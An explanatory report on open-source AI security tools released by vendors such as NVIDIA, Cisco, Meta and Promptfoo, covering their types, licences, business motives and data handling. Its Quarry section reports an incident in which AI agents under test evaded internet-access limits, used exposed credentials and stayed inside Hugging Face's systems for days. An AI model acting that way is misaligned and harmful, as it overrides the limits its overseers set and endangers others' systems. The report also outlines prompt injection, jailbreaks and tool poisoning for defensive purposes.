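# Open-source security tools from commercial AI security vendors: why they are released, what adopters gain and how dependence forms

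## What vendors release, and who owns the tools

Open-source AI security tools are programs for protecting or testing AI systems. Anyone may download, run and change these programs free of charge. Volunteers and universities make some of them, but many of the best-known come from vendors, companies that sell AI security either as their whole business or among other products. NVIDIA, for instance, gives away software that filters a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft gives away a tool for attacking one's own AI system to find its weak points. Adopters, the organisations and developers that build such tools into their own systems or tests, usually get them without signing a contract or talking to a salesperson.

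The tools exist because large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, have a weakness that older security software does not catch. A model receives its operator's instructions and other people's text through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a web page or an email can redirect it. This is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model drops its safety rules. Both matter more when the model is part of an agent, a system that can act on its own, because a misled agent may send mail, run code or query a database.

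### The kinds of tool

A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model runs and can block or change them. NVIDIA describes its NeMo Guardrails as a layer between an application's code and the language model, with five places where a developer can attach a rule. When a bank's customer types a question, for example, an input rail can reject the message or mask the account number in it. A dialog rail determines whether the model should answer or the application should use a prepared reply. If the application looks up documents, a retrieval rail can drop a suspicious passage before it reaches the model. If the model calls an outside tool, an execution rail checks the tool's input and output. An output rail checks the finished answer.

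Developers write the dialogue rules in Colang, a small language NVIDIA designed for this purpose. According to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), the software turns each incoming message into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and looks for a stored standard form that matches. If it finds a good match, it starts the dialogue flow attached to that form. If no rails are configured, the library passes requests through. Adopters therefore get a framework and some ready-made checks, but they still have to decide what to forbid.

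Guardrails AI, from a start-up of the same name, lets developers choose and combine "validators" from an online hub. Each validator checks for one type of risk. LLM Guard, from the start-up Protect AI, is a set of filters that run before and after each model call and look for leaked secrets, harmful language and injected instructions.

Red-teaming tools are used earlier, ideally before any customer sees the system. They send it simulated attacks and grade its responses. Promptfoo, a command-line program and code library, is one example. The AI newsletter Turing Post recommends including it in the automated tests that software teams run whenever they change their code, so that each new version of a chatbot has to withstand the attacks again. NVIDIA's garak probes a model for many kinds of failure, including data leakage, misinformation and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Microsoft's PyRIT (Python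 Risk Identification Tool) is more of a kit that security specialists use to assemble attacks.

Scanners inspect model files, code, tools and configurations at rest. Early scanners checked model files, because some file formats can run hidden code when someone loads the model. ModelScan, which Protect AI released in October 2023, checks for such code, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). Newer scanners examine what an agent connects to. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the vendor Straiker defines in its glossary as the standardised integration protocol for agent tools and resources. A program called an MCP server describes what it offers, such as a calendar or a code repository, and the agent's model uses the description to work out when to call it. Whoever writes the description can hide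 instructions in it, an attack called tool poisoning. Snyk Agent Scan, owned by the security firm Snyk, looks for flaws of this kind in MCP servers and in agent "skills", which are packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do. MCP gateways, a related kind of tool, sit between the agent and its MCP servers and control which tools the agent can reach.

The last category is detection models, which are themselves trained AI models. Meta built the first Llama Guard by further training its seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a red-teaming dataset to label pieces of conversation "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is far smaller, at 86 million parameters in its larger version, and classifies prompts as benign or malicious. Adopters usually run a detection model as one of several checks in a guardrail. For example, LlamaFirewall, Meta's guardrail for agents, combines Prompt Guard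 2 with a check on whether the agent is still pursuing its task and another on the code it writes.

### What the licence settles

All of these tools are called "open", but they come with rather different terms. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), published by the Open Source Initiative, is a recognised standard for software and lists ten criteria that a licence must meet. The licence must allow anyone to modify the program, redistribute it and sell it as part of a larger package. The source code must be available in the form a programmer would want to work on. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of activity, so one that allows research but not business use does not qualify.

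Vendors of open-source security tools mostly choose permissive licences. The law firm Orrick, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, lists Apache 2.0 and MIT among the popular ones and says they let a company use the code in closed, paid products, often requiring little more than credit to the original. NeMo Guardrails is under Apache 2.0. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. A bank that wants to build a guardrail into its own confidential software will generally find it much easier to get legal approval for a permissively licensed one, and so will a rival vendor that wants to build a product on it.

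Detection models need a separate term because code is the less important part of them. A model has open weights if its trained parameters can be downloaded. The Open Source Initiative points out that such a release typically omits the training code and data, so outsiders can run and fine-tune the model but cannot reproduce it or audit how it was made. Without the training data, adopters of a security tool cannot see which attacks a detector learned from, so they have to test it to find out which ones it will miss.

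Open weights may also come with more restrictive terms than open source licences. Meta distributes Llama Guard under its Llama licences. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative argues that these don't meet the open source definition because they discriminate against certain users and restrict fields of use. It adds that newer versions exclude people in the European Union. The Initiative campaigns over what "open source" means and so has a stake in the question, but anyone can check the restrictions by reading the licence. A company planning to ship a product built on Llama Guard should do so.

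Open core is a business model rather than a licence: a basic version is open source, and the company sells further features or services. *Open Source Is Not One Thing* (Ouf and Hussein, 2026) lists it as one of three ways a single firm earns money from software it publishes, along with dual licensing (offering the same code under a free and a paid licence) and hosted services. A small example is Agentmetry, a company whose free sensor records what AI coding agents do. Agent Security Index's *Agentmetry* page lists the sensor under an Apache 2.0 licence, alongside an enterprise pilot priced case by case. NVIDIA follows a looser version of this model. It introduced NeMo Guardrails as part of its larger NeMo framework, and told enterprises in *Right on Track* that they could also get the framework as a supported package within a commercial platform.

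The ten criteria of the Open Source Definition concern what people may do with code they have received, but not who approves changes, who owns the name, who can publish the next release, or whether anyone has to fix a bug. Even if two guardrails have identical licences, depending on one can therefore be quite different from depending on the other. Ouf and Hussein, who screened 3,925 papers to sort open source into fourteen types, distinguish between projects that one firm controls, projects that a neutral foundation governs, projects that volunteers run by merit, and projects that depend on a single unpaid hobbyist. They call the scheme a working hypothesis, and many projects fit more than one type, but the basic distinction seems hard to dispute.

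Most of the tools above belong to the first type. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), a paper on licence changes and their aftermath, describes the result as an imbalance of power, because the company can make decisions about the project alone. The company can also stop paying the project's maintainers, and the project may then lose most of them at once. In either case, adopters keep the right to use and change the copy they already have.

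### The owners

A tool's owner is the company that controls its repository, name and releases at a given time. Owners of AI security tools fall into roughly four types, according to how much of the company depends on the tool.

A start-up such as Agentmetry depends on its open-source tool for nearly all of its business, as Guardrails AI and Promptfoo did when they began. Such a company has a strong reason to maintain its tool, but also a fair chance of running out of money or being bought. For large security firms such as Snyk and Cisco, a tool is one product among many. On 28 October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, a rule language and engine for detecting multi-step attacks in records of an agent's actions. Cisco already runs Quarry inside its commercial product AI Defense, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* listing. Chip and cloud companies, chiefly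 NVIDIA (NeMo Guardrails, garak) and Microsoft (PyRIT), earn little from security tools compared with AI hardware or computing. They could fund a free guardrail indefinitely, but could also drop it with little effect on their revenue.

AI laboratories are the fourth group. Meta has published Llama Guard since its first release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported on 9 March that OpenAI had agreed to buy Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. The deal gives OpenAI ownership of a widely used tool for testing models, including OpenAI's own.

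The sorting holds only for a given date, because tools change owners. Protect AI bought one of its early open tools, the prompt-injection detector Rebuff, in July 2023, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks later bought Protect AI. Not every owner fits the categories either. On 9 September 2026 Harvey (2026), which sells AI agents for legal work, announced that it had acquired Guardrails AI and that the founders and their team would join its product and engineering staff. Harvey said it wanted the team to help make its agents more reliable.

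### How much is open

The most detailed public count comes from the Agent Security Index, an online directory of tools for securing AI agents. Its *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) covers 83 tools as of 24 October. It classes 37 of them (44.6%) as open source or as having an open-source edition, 42 as purely commercial and four as services of cloud providers. The directory's staff take facts from each vendor's own site, the code-hosting site GitHub or another public source that they link, and leave a field blank where they could not confirm something. They have not yet tested any of the products.

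| Category | Tools listed | Open or partly open | With an acquisition record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateways and scanners | 14 | 11 (79%) | 1 (7%) |
| Agent audit and observability (logging what agents did) | 12 | 9 (75%) | 6 (50%) |
| AI red teaming and evaluation | 14 | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) |
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | 16 | 5 (31%) | 6 (38%) |
| Agent identity and authorisation | 15 | 2 (13%) | 4 (27%) |
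| Agent runtime security and posture (finding and policing agents across a company) | 12 | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) |
| All | 83 | 37 (44.6%) | 23 (27.7%) |

The share of tools that are open source varies widely by category. Tools that a single developer can install and try in an afternoon are mostly open. Platforms that monitor every agent in a large company, or issue credentials to them, are nearly all closed. The Index found no public price for 38 of the 62 tools that are not purely open source, so buyers have to ask what many of the closed tools cost.

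These counts are small, so the percentages are rough. One more open product in runtime security would have raised that category's open share from 8% to 15%. The directory also lists what its editors have found and is not a sample of the market. By 20 November the Agent Security Index had grown to 102 tools, 42 of them open, and the open share had fallen to 41%. But 11 of the 19 additions were in runtime security, the most closed category in October, so the fall probably reflects where the editors were looking more than any move away from open source.

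The Index also uses a somewhat loose definition of "open", and a strict count would be a little lower. It recorded a licence for 36 of the 37 open tools. Of these, 20 use Apache 2.0, 12 use MIT and two use copyleft licences. Another uses the Elastic License 2.0, which doesn't meet the Open Source Definition because it forbids offering the software to others as a hosted service. The last uses MIT with an exception for certain directories, which makes it open core within a single repository. The Index also classes Meta's whole security collection, including Llama Guard, as open source.

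A tool can count as open even if it is no longer maintained. Only five guardrails count as open. Protect AI's LLM Guard was archived on 9 July 2026, so its repository is read-only and gets no further fixes. The developer of Vigil, a library that scans prompts for injections, last changed its code in January 2024. Harvey has just taken over Guardrails AI. Only NeMo Guardrails and Meta's collection are still active under the company that first released them.

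Changes of ownership are common across the directory. In October, 23 of the 83 listings had an acquisition record, 14 of them first dated 2026 and the other nine 2025. Two of the records cover the same purchase of Protect AI, and six describe deals that the parties had announced but not marked as complete. The figure includes both open and closed products. It also leaves out some moves that matter to adopters, such as the transfer of Snyk Agent Scan's repository to Snyk, which the Index notes but does not count as an acquisition. By 20 November the Index labelled 28 tools "acquired or parent-owned", but this is a looser category, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

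Companies that compete for the same customers give away most of what they make in some categories and almost nothing in others. The first question is why they release anything at all. The second is who benefits, since a free tool may save an adopter a great deal of work or merely make it a potential customer for the vendor. Because ownership changes so often, adopters also have to ask who will control a tool a year after they build on it.

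## Why a company gives a security tool away

A company that publishes its code can no longer charge much for it, and competitors may use it too. The usual economic explanation of why firms do this anyway goes back to Lerner and Tirole's *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), which compares it to giving away a razor to sell blades. Releasing code makes sense if it raises the firm's profit on something else it sells by more than the firm would have earned from selling the code. Firms should therefore be most tempted to release a program when they are too small to compete in its market, or so far behind the leader that they are about to drop out.

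Lerner and Tirole drew on interviews and four short case studies (the Apache web server, Linux, Perl and the mail program Sendmail) and did no statistical testing. Individual programmers started all four projects, so the argument about companies is mostly theory, though it fits AI security rather well.

### When release pays

The reasoning can be put in one line. Release pays if

N × c × V + S > M + F + R

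N is the number of organisations that use the free tool. The conversion rate c is the share of them that become paying customers in a year because of it, and V is the yearly profit on a contract. S is strategic value, meaning anything the company gains outside those contracts, such as higher sales of another product. On the other side of the inequality, M is the cost of maintaining a public project, F is the profit lost on customers who would have paid but now use the free version, and R is the profit lost to rivals who reuse the code. Each term is measured relative to keeping the code closed, so the inequality compares the two choices directly.

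In an example with invented numbers, a start-up sells a closed testing tool to 25 customers at a yearly profit of $40,000 each, or $1 million in total. It then publishes a basic version, which 4,000 organisations start using. If 1% of them become customers, the start-up gains 40 contracts worth $1.6 million a year. But ten of the original customers switch to the free version (a loss of $400,000), five go to a rival that has built the code into its own product ($200,000), and maintaining the public project costs $800,000. With S at zero, the left side is $1.6 million and the right side is $1.4 million, so the start-up's yearly profit rises to $1.2 million. If only 0.8% of users convert, however, it gains 32 contracts and earns $880,000, less than if it had kept the tool closed.

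A small change in the conversion rate can reverse the result, and the company has to guess that rate in advance. It also can't easily undo a mistake, because users keep their rights to any version it has already published.

A company's earnings from keeping its code closed also depend on its competitors. *Why Do Commercial Firms Open the Source Code* models release as a two-stage game between firms that sell competing software. If open code makes the product at least moderately more valuable to customers, the firms may find it optimal to publish even when this lowers their profits. Something like this may be happening in red teaming. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies for investors, describes NVIDIA's free garak as a source of pressure on Promptfoo, because developers have come to expect basic testing tools to be free. A start-up that tried to charge for such tools now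 might find too few paying customers to sustain a business.

### Free users who later pay

Promptfoo is the clearest example of the first term in the model. A developer installs the free program without asking permission, tries it on a real chatbot and perhaps adds it to the team's automatic tests. Other teams in the company start using it. Eventually a manager wants to see everyone's results in one place, or an auditor asks for a compliance report. The company then needs features that Promptfoo sells, and it already knows that the product works before a salesperson calls.

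Sacra describes the free version as Promptfoo's main way of finding customers. It allows a fairly generous 10,000 probes a month (a probe is one request sent to the system under test), and heavy users who reach that limit can buy more. Promptfoo also pays for the computing power used to generate and grade attacks, so charging by the probe keeps its income roughly in line with its costs.

Free users can help a vendor even if they never pay. According to Sacra, a large group of developers exposes Promptfoo to more kinds of failure than its own researchers could find, and the company adds the new attacks it learns about to the product. This is plausible, but companies with free tools often promote this kind of advantage to investors. Sacra doesn't give a conversion rate for Promptfoo, so it is hard to say how often downloads lead to contracts.

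Even the number of users can be hard to establish. When Protect AI bought Laiyer AI, the start-up that wrote LLM Guard, in January 2024, the subheading of its press release gave the open-source tool more than 2.5 million downloads a month. The body of the release splits that figure into about 13,000 downloads of the software library and 2.5 million downloads of Laiyer's detection models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some of those model downloads probably came from people using the models in other programs, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. Using 2.5 million as N would therefore give a far too optimistic answer.

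### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements if making one cheaper or better increases demand for the other. Lerner and Tirole give the example of Intel. If Linux, which is free, replaced Windows on personal computers, the computers would cost less and Intel would sell more processors, without earning anything from Linux itself.

NVIDIA's position is similar. Suppose a bank has held back a customer-service chatbot because it might reveal account details. A free guardrail reduces that worry, so the bank launches the chatbot, which needs chips of the kind NVIDIA sells. Many guardrail checks also call an AI model, which takes some more computing power. The same argument applies to Microsoft, which gives away PyRIT and rents out computing power.

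The calculation is also very different for a company this large. Suppose, in another invented case, that a chip maker with a yearly profit of $50 billion spends $800,000 a year on a free guardrail it never intended to sell. The guardrail pays for itself if it raises the company's profit by 0.0016%. Nobody could find an effect that small in the accounts, so a manager can easily justify the project.

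Lerner and Tirole point out that corporate support of open source has a free-rider problem. If safer chatbots increase demand for chips, for example, NVIDIA's competitors sell more chips too, without paying for the guardrail. Lerner and Tirole expect companies to spend little in such cases unless those who benefit organise a consortium. But a company with a large enough market share may benefit enough to pay for the tool alone, and NVIDIA sells far more AI chips than anyone else.

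For agent platforms, the complement is the agent. OpenAI wants companies to run agents on Frontier, and they will be more willing to do so if they can test the agents first. As an independent start-up, Promptfoo needed its free users to become customers, but OpenAI can use the tool to help sell Frontier even if nobody buys another Promptfoo subscription. An acquisition can therefore change the incentive to keep a tool free, even though the licence stays the same.

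### Setting the format: Project Quarry

Some companies release a tool because they want others to build on it. Cisco built Project Quarry, the rule language it released in October, to catch sequences of agent actions that are suspicious only in combination. For example, an agent may have permission to read a configuration file and to send a web request, but if the file contains passwords and the request goes to an outside server, the agent may be leaking them.

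Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* gives an example of a rule that raises an alert if an outside request occurs within four steps of the agent reading secrets. Quarry converts each rule it loads into a finite-state machine, a simple program that moves from one state to the next as events arrive. An error in the rule stops the process before any session data comes in. Rules can also use machine-learning models, for example to look for instructions hidden in an image.

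Goodtech compares Quarry to Snort, YARA and Sigma, formats for describing network intrusions, malicious files and suspicious log entries. Security teams exchange rules in these formats, so a rule that one analyst writes after an attack can protect many other organisations. Cisco has owned Snort since it bought the security company Sourcefire in 2013, and it presumably hopes to repeat that success.

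Cisco's return would come through AI Defense, its commercial product, which already runs Quarry. When outsiders publish useful rules, Cisco doesn't have to write them. A company with its own collection of Quarry rules would also find AI Defense easier to adopt than a product that can't read them. The Apache 2.0 licence lets Cisco's rivals build Quarry into their products too, so Cisco's advantage is mainly its head start and its control over the next version of the language. The licence also doesn't require anyone to share their rules, and companies may well keep their best ones private.

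Adopters get detections they can read and change. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a Quarry alert includes the operations that set it off, so an analyst can check whether the alert makes sense. Adopters can also write their own rules and test them before use. Quarry passes its findings to other security components, which can then warn someone or block the action. It does not control access or stop every threat by itself.

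It is still unclear how well Quarry works in practice. Cisco's chief example is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents under test got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Investigators later reconstructed some 17,600 actions, most of which looked ordinary. Quarry is meant for this kind of attack, but according to Antipov, Cisco has not run it on the real logs. Cisco instead used the published timeline to work out where Quarry's rules might have caught the agents, and it is much easier to write a rule for an attack after reading how it happened.

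Cisco also has competition from another open format, described in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. It is MIT-licensed and already had more than 400 rules for prompt injection, compromised skills and similar attacks, each with test cases. Like Cisco's format, it borrows from Sigma and YARA. A format is valuable mostly because other people use it, so if security teams settle on Agent Threat Rules, Cisco will have developed a language that helps only its own product. Quarry is a little over a month old, so it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

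### Setting the format: rivals inside NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA has got further with NeMo Guardrails, because other security companies already plug their paid services into it. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* (2025) describes the company's own integration. NeMo Guardrails first checks each prompt against the developer's own rules. If none of them blocks it, the prompt goes to Palo Alto Networks' servers, which allow or block it. Palo Alto Networks advertises that the service detects 24 types of prompt injection in eight languages.

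Palo Alto Networks did this with a custom action, which is code that a developer adds to the guardrail. Other companies have put connectors into the library itself. The release notes in GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) list one for Trend Micro's Vision One in October 2025, one for Cisco AI Defense in November 2025 and one for CrowdStrike's AIDR in March 2026. The four companies compete with each other, and their detectors compete with the ones NVIDIA supplies.

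Security companies take part because the connectors bring them customers. A developer who already sends every message through NeMo Guardrails can add CrowdStrike's or Cisco's checks without redesigning the application. The security company doesn't have to persuade developers to install another layer, and it still charges for the service behind the connector. Its detection models stay on its own servers, so others can't download and copy them.

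NVIDIA gets a better product and some free labour. The vendors' employees probably do at least part of the work on the connectors. The contributor who updated the Trend Micro connector in March 2026 has a user name beginning with "trend", and a contributor with "fiddlerai" in their name updated the connector for Fiddler, another vendor. Each new connector also gives developers another reason to choose NeMo Guardrails over other frameworks. Adopters can compare several detectors within one framework, and replacing a detector should be easier than replacing the framework.

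NVIDIA nevertheless decides what goes into the library. In January 2026 it added a free detector for personal data, which the release notes describe as an "open alternative to PrivateAI", a commercial service that developers could already connect to the library. In March it introduced a faster engine for input and output checks, which at first supported NVIDIA's own checks for content safety, topics and jailbreaks. Both decisions have innocent explanations, since users like free options and engineers start with the models they know best. But a vendor that reaches its customers through NVIDIA's library runs the risk that NVIDIA will offer them something similar for free.

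### Reputation, hiring and trust

Security products are hard to judge from the outside. If a detector blocks nothing, the customer can't tell whether it missed attacks or there were none. Publishing the code lets a buyer's engineers read it and attack it themselves, which makes the vendor seem more trustworthy. Protect AI used this as a selling point for LLM Guard, calling it transparent, in contrast to the "closed-source, untested options" elsewhere on the market.

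The effect on hiring has a stronger basis in theory. Lerner and Tirole argue that open code lets outsiders see who wrote what, whether it worked and how difficult the problem was. Public work therefore advertises a programmer's skill, and a company that offers such work can attract talented people. The same visibility makes them easier to poach, which is why some firms prefer not to reveal who their best programmers are. Lerner and Tirole add that students and other programmers can learn a free tool before they start a job. If a vendor's tool is popular, its new employees and those of its customers may already know how to use it.

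A well-regarded free tool also improves the reputation of the vendor's other products. Cisco lists its free scanners for agent skills, MCP servers and communication between agents on the same page as the software kit for connecting to AI Defense. A developer who comes for a scanner and likes it will at least learn that the paid product exists. How often this leads to a sale is unknown.

A release can fail to attract outside developers if they doubt the company's commitment. In 1998 Netscape published part of its web browser's code, and outside developers made only about two dozen contributions in the first year. Lerner and Tirole mostly blame the code itself, because outsiders could not work on one part without understanding the others. But Netscape had also held back much of the code, and at first it wanted the right to put outsiders' work into its own closed products. Developers took this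 as a sign that it was not committed. AI security vendors that want credit for openness face the same problem, since the more control they keep, the less a release improves their reputation.

### Investors and acquirers

A start-up can also release a tool mainly to impress potential investors or acquirers. A popular tool is evidence that the founders can build something developers want, even before the company has many sales. Lerner and Tirole name Sun, Netscape and Red Hat as companies whose founders had shown their talent in open source before raising money.

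Some AI security start-ups that released free tools have attracted investors or buyers. Sacra reports that Promptfoo raised $5 million in July 2024 and another $18.4 million a year later, at a valuation of about $85.5 million, before OpenAI agreed to buy it in 2026. Protect AI bought Laiyer AI, whose free tool had been widely downloaded, and announced a commercial version. These are the successes, and nobody seems to have counted the start-ups that released a guardrail and attracted no interest from investors.

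The best statistical evidence comes from Conti, Peukert and Roche (2025), in *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor*. They linked data on 160,065 US start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding, to their activity on GitHub, and matched start-ups that were active there with similar ones that weren't. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much the chance of getting funded changed after a start-up began to engage with open source, then subtracted the change over the same period among the matched companies. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and trends that affect everyone, such as a boom in venture capital.

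Conti and colleagues found that early-stage start-ups became substantially more likely to get funding after engaging with open-source communities, though their abstract gives no figure. The link was weaker for companies that used GitHub only for internal development, which suggests that contact with outsiders matters. Start-ups with novel technology tended to benefit more, but those in highly competitive markets did not, perhaps because rivals could use what they revealed.

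Difference-in-differences cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. Hiring an excellent engineer could by itself make a start-up both more active on GitHub and more attractive to investors. Founders may also step up their public work because they are about to look for money. Roche (2021), describing an earlier version of the study, reports that start-ups became more active on GitHub in the twelve months before their first funding round and less active in the twelve months after it. This pattern would fit start-ups trying to impress investors, but it would also fit start-ups that rushed to build a first product out of free components and could afford to develop more of their own after the funding round.

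A more basic problem with applying the study to security tools is that it measures engagement with open source, which includes using other people's code. A start-up that gives away a scanner is releasing its own code. Conti and colleagues think access to outside knowledge is an important part of the explanation, and Roche likewise found that the increase before funding was especially strong in activities that relied on technology from outside the company. The study also found less benefit in crowded markets, and AI security is one. It therefore gives some support to the idea that open source helps start-ups raise money, but rather little to the idea that giving away a security tool does.

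### The vendors' own explanation

Vendors usually talk about shared defence. "The true enemy isn't our competitor. It's the adversary," Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, told VentureBeat in 2025. In the same article, Niv Braun, chief executive of the AI security start-up Noma Security, said the community his company was building was worth far more than any year's revenue. On 23 November 2026, Cisco announced Shirudo, an open-source project with OpenAI that is meant to make infrastructure secure by default and able to defend itself (Cisco, 2026).

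Attackers reuse their methods, so a rule that one company publishes can protect thousands of others at almost no extra cost. Some releases are also hard to explain by sales alone. Cisco gave Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding tools, to an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI. Cisco says its engineers will keep working on the project, which it also uses internally. In *Announcing Foundry Security Spec*, Cisco published a design for a team of security agents, each with a defined role, and left others to write the software. Neither release obviously brings in customers, though both may help Cisco's reputation and encourage others to build systems its way.

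Releasing a security tool usually serves both shared defence and the vendor's own interests, so a vendor can sincerely believe in both. VentureBeat says that contributing to open source builds a lasting competitive advantage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in March 2026 Cisco announced DefenseClaw, an open-source project for securing agents, together with updates to its commercial Splunk products. The timing is little evidence of why the engineers built DefenseClaw, but it suggests that the marketing department saw a use for it.

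Almost all products for runtime security and agent identity are closed, while most scanners and testing tools are open. Of the two explanations, shared defence fits this pattern less well. If it were the main motive, vendors should release the most tools where attacks do the most harm, which is where agents are running with access to real systems.

### Why runtime and identity products stay closed

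Part of the reason is that vendors want to sell these products. Sacra expects Promptfoo's move from occasional tests to constant monitoring to take it into a "stickier and higher-value category". Promptfoo already gives away its basic testing program but includes its MCP proxy, which controls and records an agent's access to tools, only in the enterprise product. In the model, F would be very large for a company that gave its runtime platform away.

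A free release would also bring in fewer new customers. A platform that watches every agent in a bank has to be connected to the bank's clouds, logs and login systems, and several departments have to agree to it. The buyer is typically a head of security, who would compare products and talk to salespeople anyway. Most of the organisations that would install the free version were already potential customers, so the release would add few new ones.

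A start-up also risks losing much more to rivals by giving away its whole runtime platform than by giving away a scanner. Sacra points out that a company with a Cisco contract can add Cisco's AI security without evaluating a new supplier. If the start-up published its platform under a permissive licence, a firm with thousands of salespeople could offer the same thing to customers the start-up would never reach.

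Buyers also want someone to hold responsible if a product wrongly blocks payments or lets an agent into the wrong database. Lerner and Tirole note that the lack of liability makes users worry more about the quality of open-source software than of commercial software. This explains why customers would pay for a contract, but not why the code has to be closed. Red Hat built a large business on supporting Linux, which anyone can download. A vendor could sell support for open agent identity software in the same way, and the few open products in these categories may show whether that works.

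Cisco has opened part of its runtime security but still sells AI Defense. Outsiders can improve Quarry's rules, and they may know about attacks that Cisco has never seen. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes the paid product as combining an overview of a company's AI systems with supply-chain scanning and automated red teaming. Cisco is now adding to it one of Anthropic's most capable models, which Cisco could not give away because it doesn't own it.

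## Which parts are open and which stay with the vendor

A single tool often has both free and paid parts. An open-source scanner, for example, may collect information and display results, while the analysis happens on the vendor's servers. The licence covers the downloaded code but does not grant the right to use those servers.

### The parts of a tool

Adopters mainly need to know where each part runs. Software on the adopter's own machine keeps working after the vendor abandons it, though it slowly goes out of date. When the vendor switches off a server, everything that needs it stops working the same day.

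The client code is the program the adopter installs, which finds files, sends requests and prints results. If it is open, the adopter can check what it does with data, fix it and adapt it. When the vendor stops releasing new versions, old copies still run, but the adopter has to repair whatever breaks as other software changes.

Detection rules determine what the tool flags. With open rules, a bank's security team can see why a harmless customer message set off an alert and correct the rule. If the rules stay on the vendor's server, the team sees only the alert. Rules also go out of date quickly, so a copy that nobody updates will miss new attacks.

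When a detector is a trained model, the weights matter more than the rules. Adopters who have downloaded the weights can run the detector offline, retrain it on their own messages and count on it behaving the same way next month. The vendor may stop offering the download, but it can't remove the copies people already have. A model behind a hosted service can change or disappear without any action by the adopter.

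Red-teaming tools also need a test generator, usually a model that writes attacks to suit the application. If a vendor withdraws the generator, an adopter who saved the old attacks can still rerun them to check that past problems stay fixed. But those attacks won't cover features added later, such as a new refund feature in a bank's application.

With hosted inference, the vendor runs the detection or test-generating model on its own servers. Losing access to the model is a nuisance during testing, but it can be an emergency for a guardrail because customers are waiting for answers. The application then has to let messages through unchecked ("fail open") or block them ("fail closed"). NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a new connector to a guardrail service from the company F5 that lets developers choose between the two.

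A results store keeps past findings, which an auditor may ask for. Results saved locally stay with the adopter, but a history on the vendor's servers can be lost when the account closes unless someone exports it first. A management console combines results from many teams and machines. Without it, each scan still works, but someone has to collect the reports from each machine.

Telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, is the only part an adopter could lose without noticing. Open code lets the adopter see what the program sends and remove the lines that send it.

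### Promptfoo: local tests, hosted attacks

Promptfoo handles ordinary evaluations and red teaming differently. In an evaluation, a developer writes the questions and the conditions a good answer must meet. The program runs on the developer's machine, sends the questions directly to the model provider and stores the results locally. Red teaming also needs something to generate the attacks.

Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, as it stood in October 2026, divides a red-team run into three operations: generating the tests, sending them to the system under test, and grading the responses. The adopter's machine always sends the tests and receives the responses. Generation and grading can run there or on Promptfoo's servers, depending on the settings.

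If a bank runs the free program without configuring a model for it, and the program finds no OpenAI key or usable login for ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it uses Promptfoo's servers. It sends them the developer's description of the chatbot's purpose, the settings of the chosen tests and the developer's email address, which Promptfoo uses to track usage. The servers return the attacks. The bank's machine sends each attack to the chatbot, then sends the attack, the chatbot's response and the grading criteria to Promptfoo, which judges the response. If an attack gets the chatbot to reveal a customer's balance, Promptfoo receives that too, so the bank would be wise to test with invented customers.

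By default, the program doesn't send model weights, the adopter's files or keys stored in the machine's settings. However, one command that works on documents always sends their full contents, even if the adopter has its own key. Promptfoo also warns developers not to type real passwords or keys into its target setup forms, because the forms can send them to its servers.

Once the bank sets an OpenAI key, generation and grading move to its OpenAI account, and Promptfoo's servers usually get only telemetry. Since OpenAI agreed in March to buy Promptfoo, an adopter that wants to keep its test results away from OpenAI should probably choose another provider or run a model itself.

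Even then, the bank can't run everything. Promptfoo calls a set of tests for one kind of failure a plugin, and it keeps many plugins "remote-only". These include:

- harmful content
- bias
- particular fields (medicine, finance, insurance, pharmacy and e-commerce)
- five security plugins, including one for prompt injection

Promptfoo also lists nine remote-only strategies, five of them for jailbreaks. Strategies determine how an attack reaches the target. A bank that refuses to send data to Promptfoo loses the finance plugins, which it would probably want most.

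The free limit on probes also applies to adopters who supply their own model, even if they run it on their own hardware, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, an older page. Probes run that way cost Promptfoo very little, so the limit can't exist only to cover computing costs.

In its FAQ, Promptfoo lists five settings for offline use. They turn off telemetry, update checks, sharing and remote generation, among other things, but Promptfoo says they "are not a network firewall". For example, turning off only remote generation leaves account and licence checks running. A bank with good network engineers could block outgoing traffic itself, connect a local model and run the remaining tests. But to run every plugin on an isolated network, it would need the paid edition, Enterprise On-Prem, which runs the models behind the remote-only plugins inside the customer's network.

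Promptfoo's telemetry records which commands and types of test people run, but not the content. *Data Handling and Privacy* adds that telemetry may include the user's email address if the program has one on file, but Promptfoo's FAQ says the company collects no personal information through product analytics. These statements are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to assume that the address is sent. Users can turn telemetry off with one setting, but the program then sends a single notice, possibly with the email address, so that Promptfoo can count the people who opted out.

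### Snyk Agent Scan: an open client for a closed service

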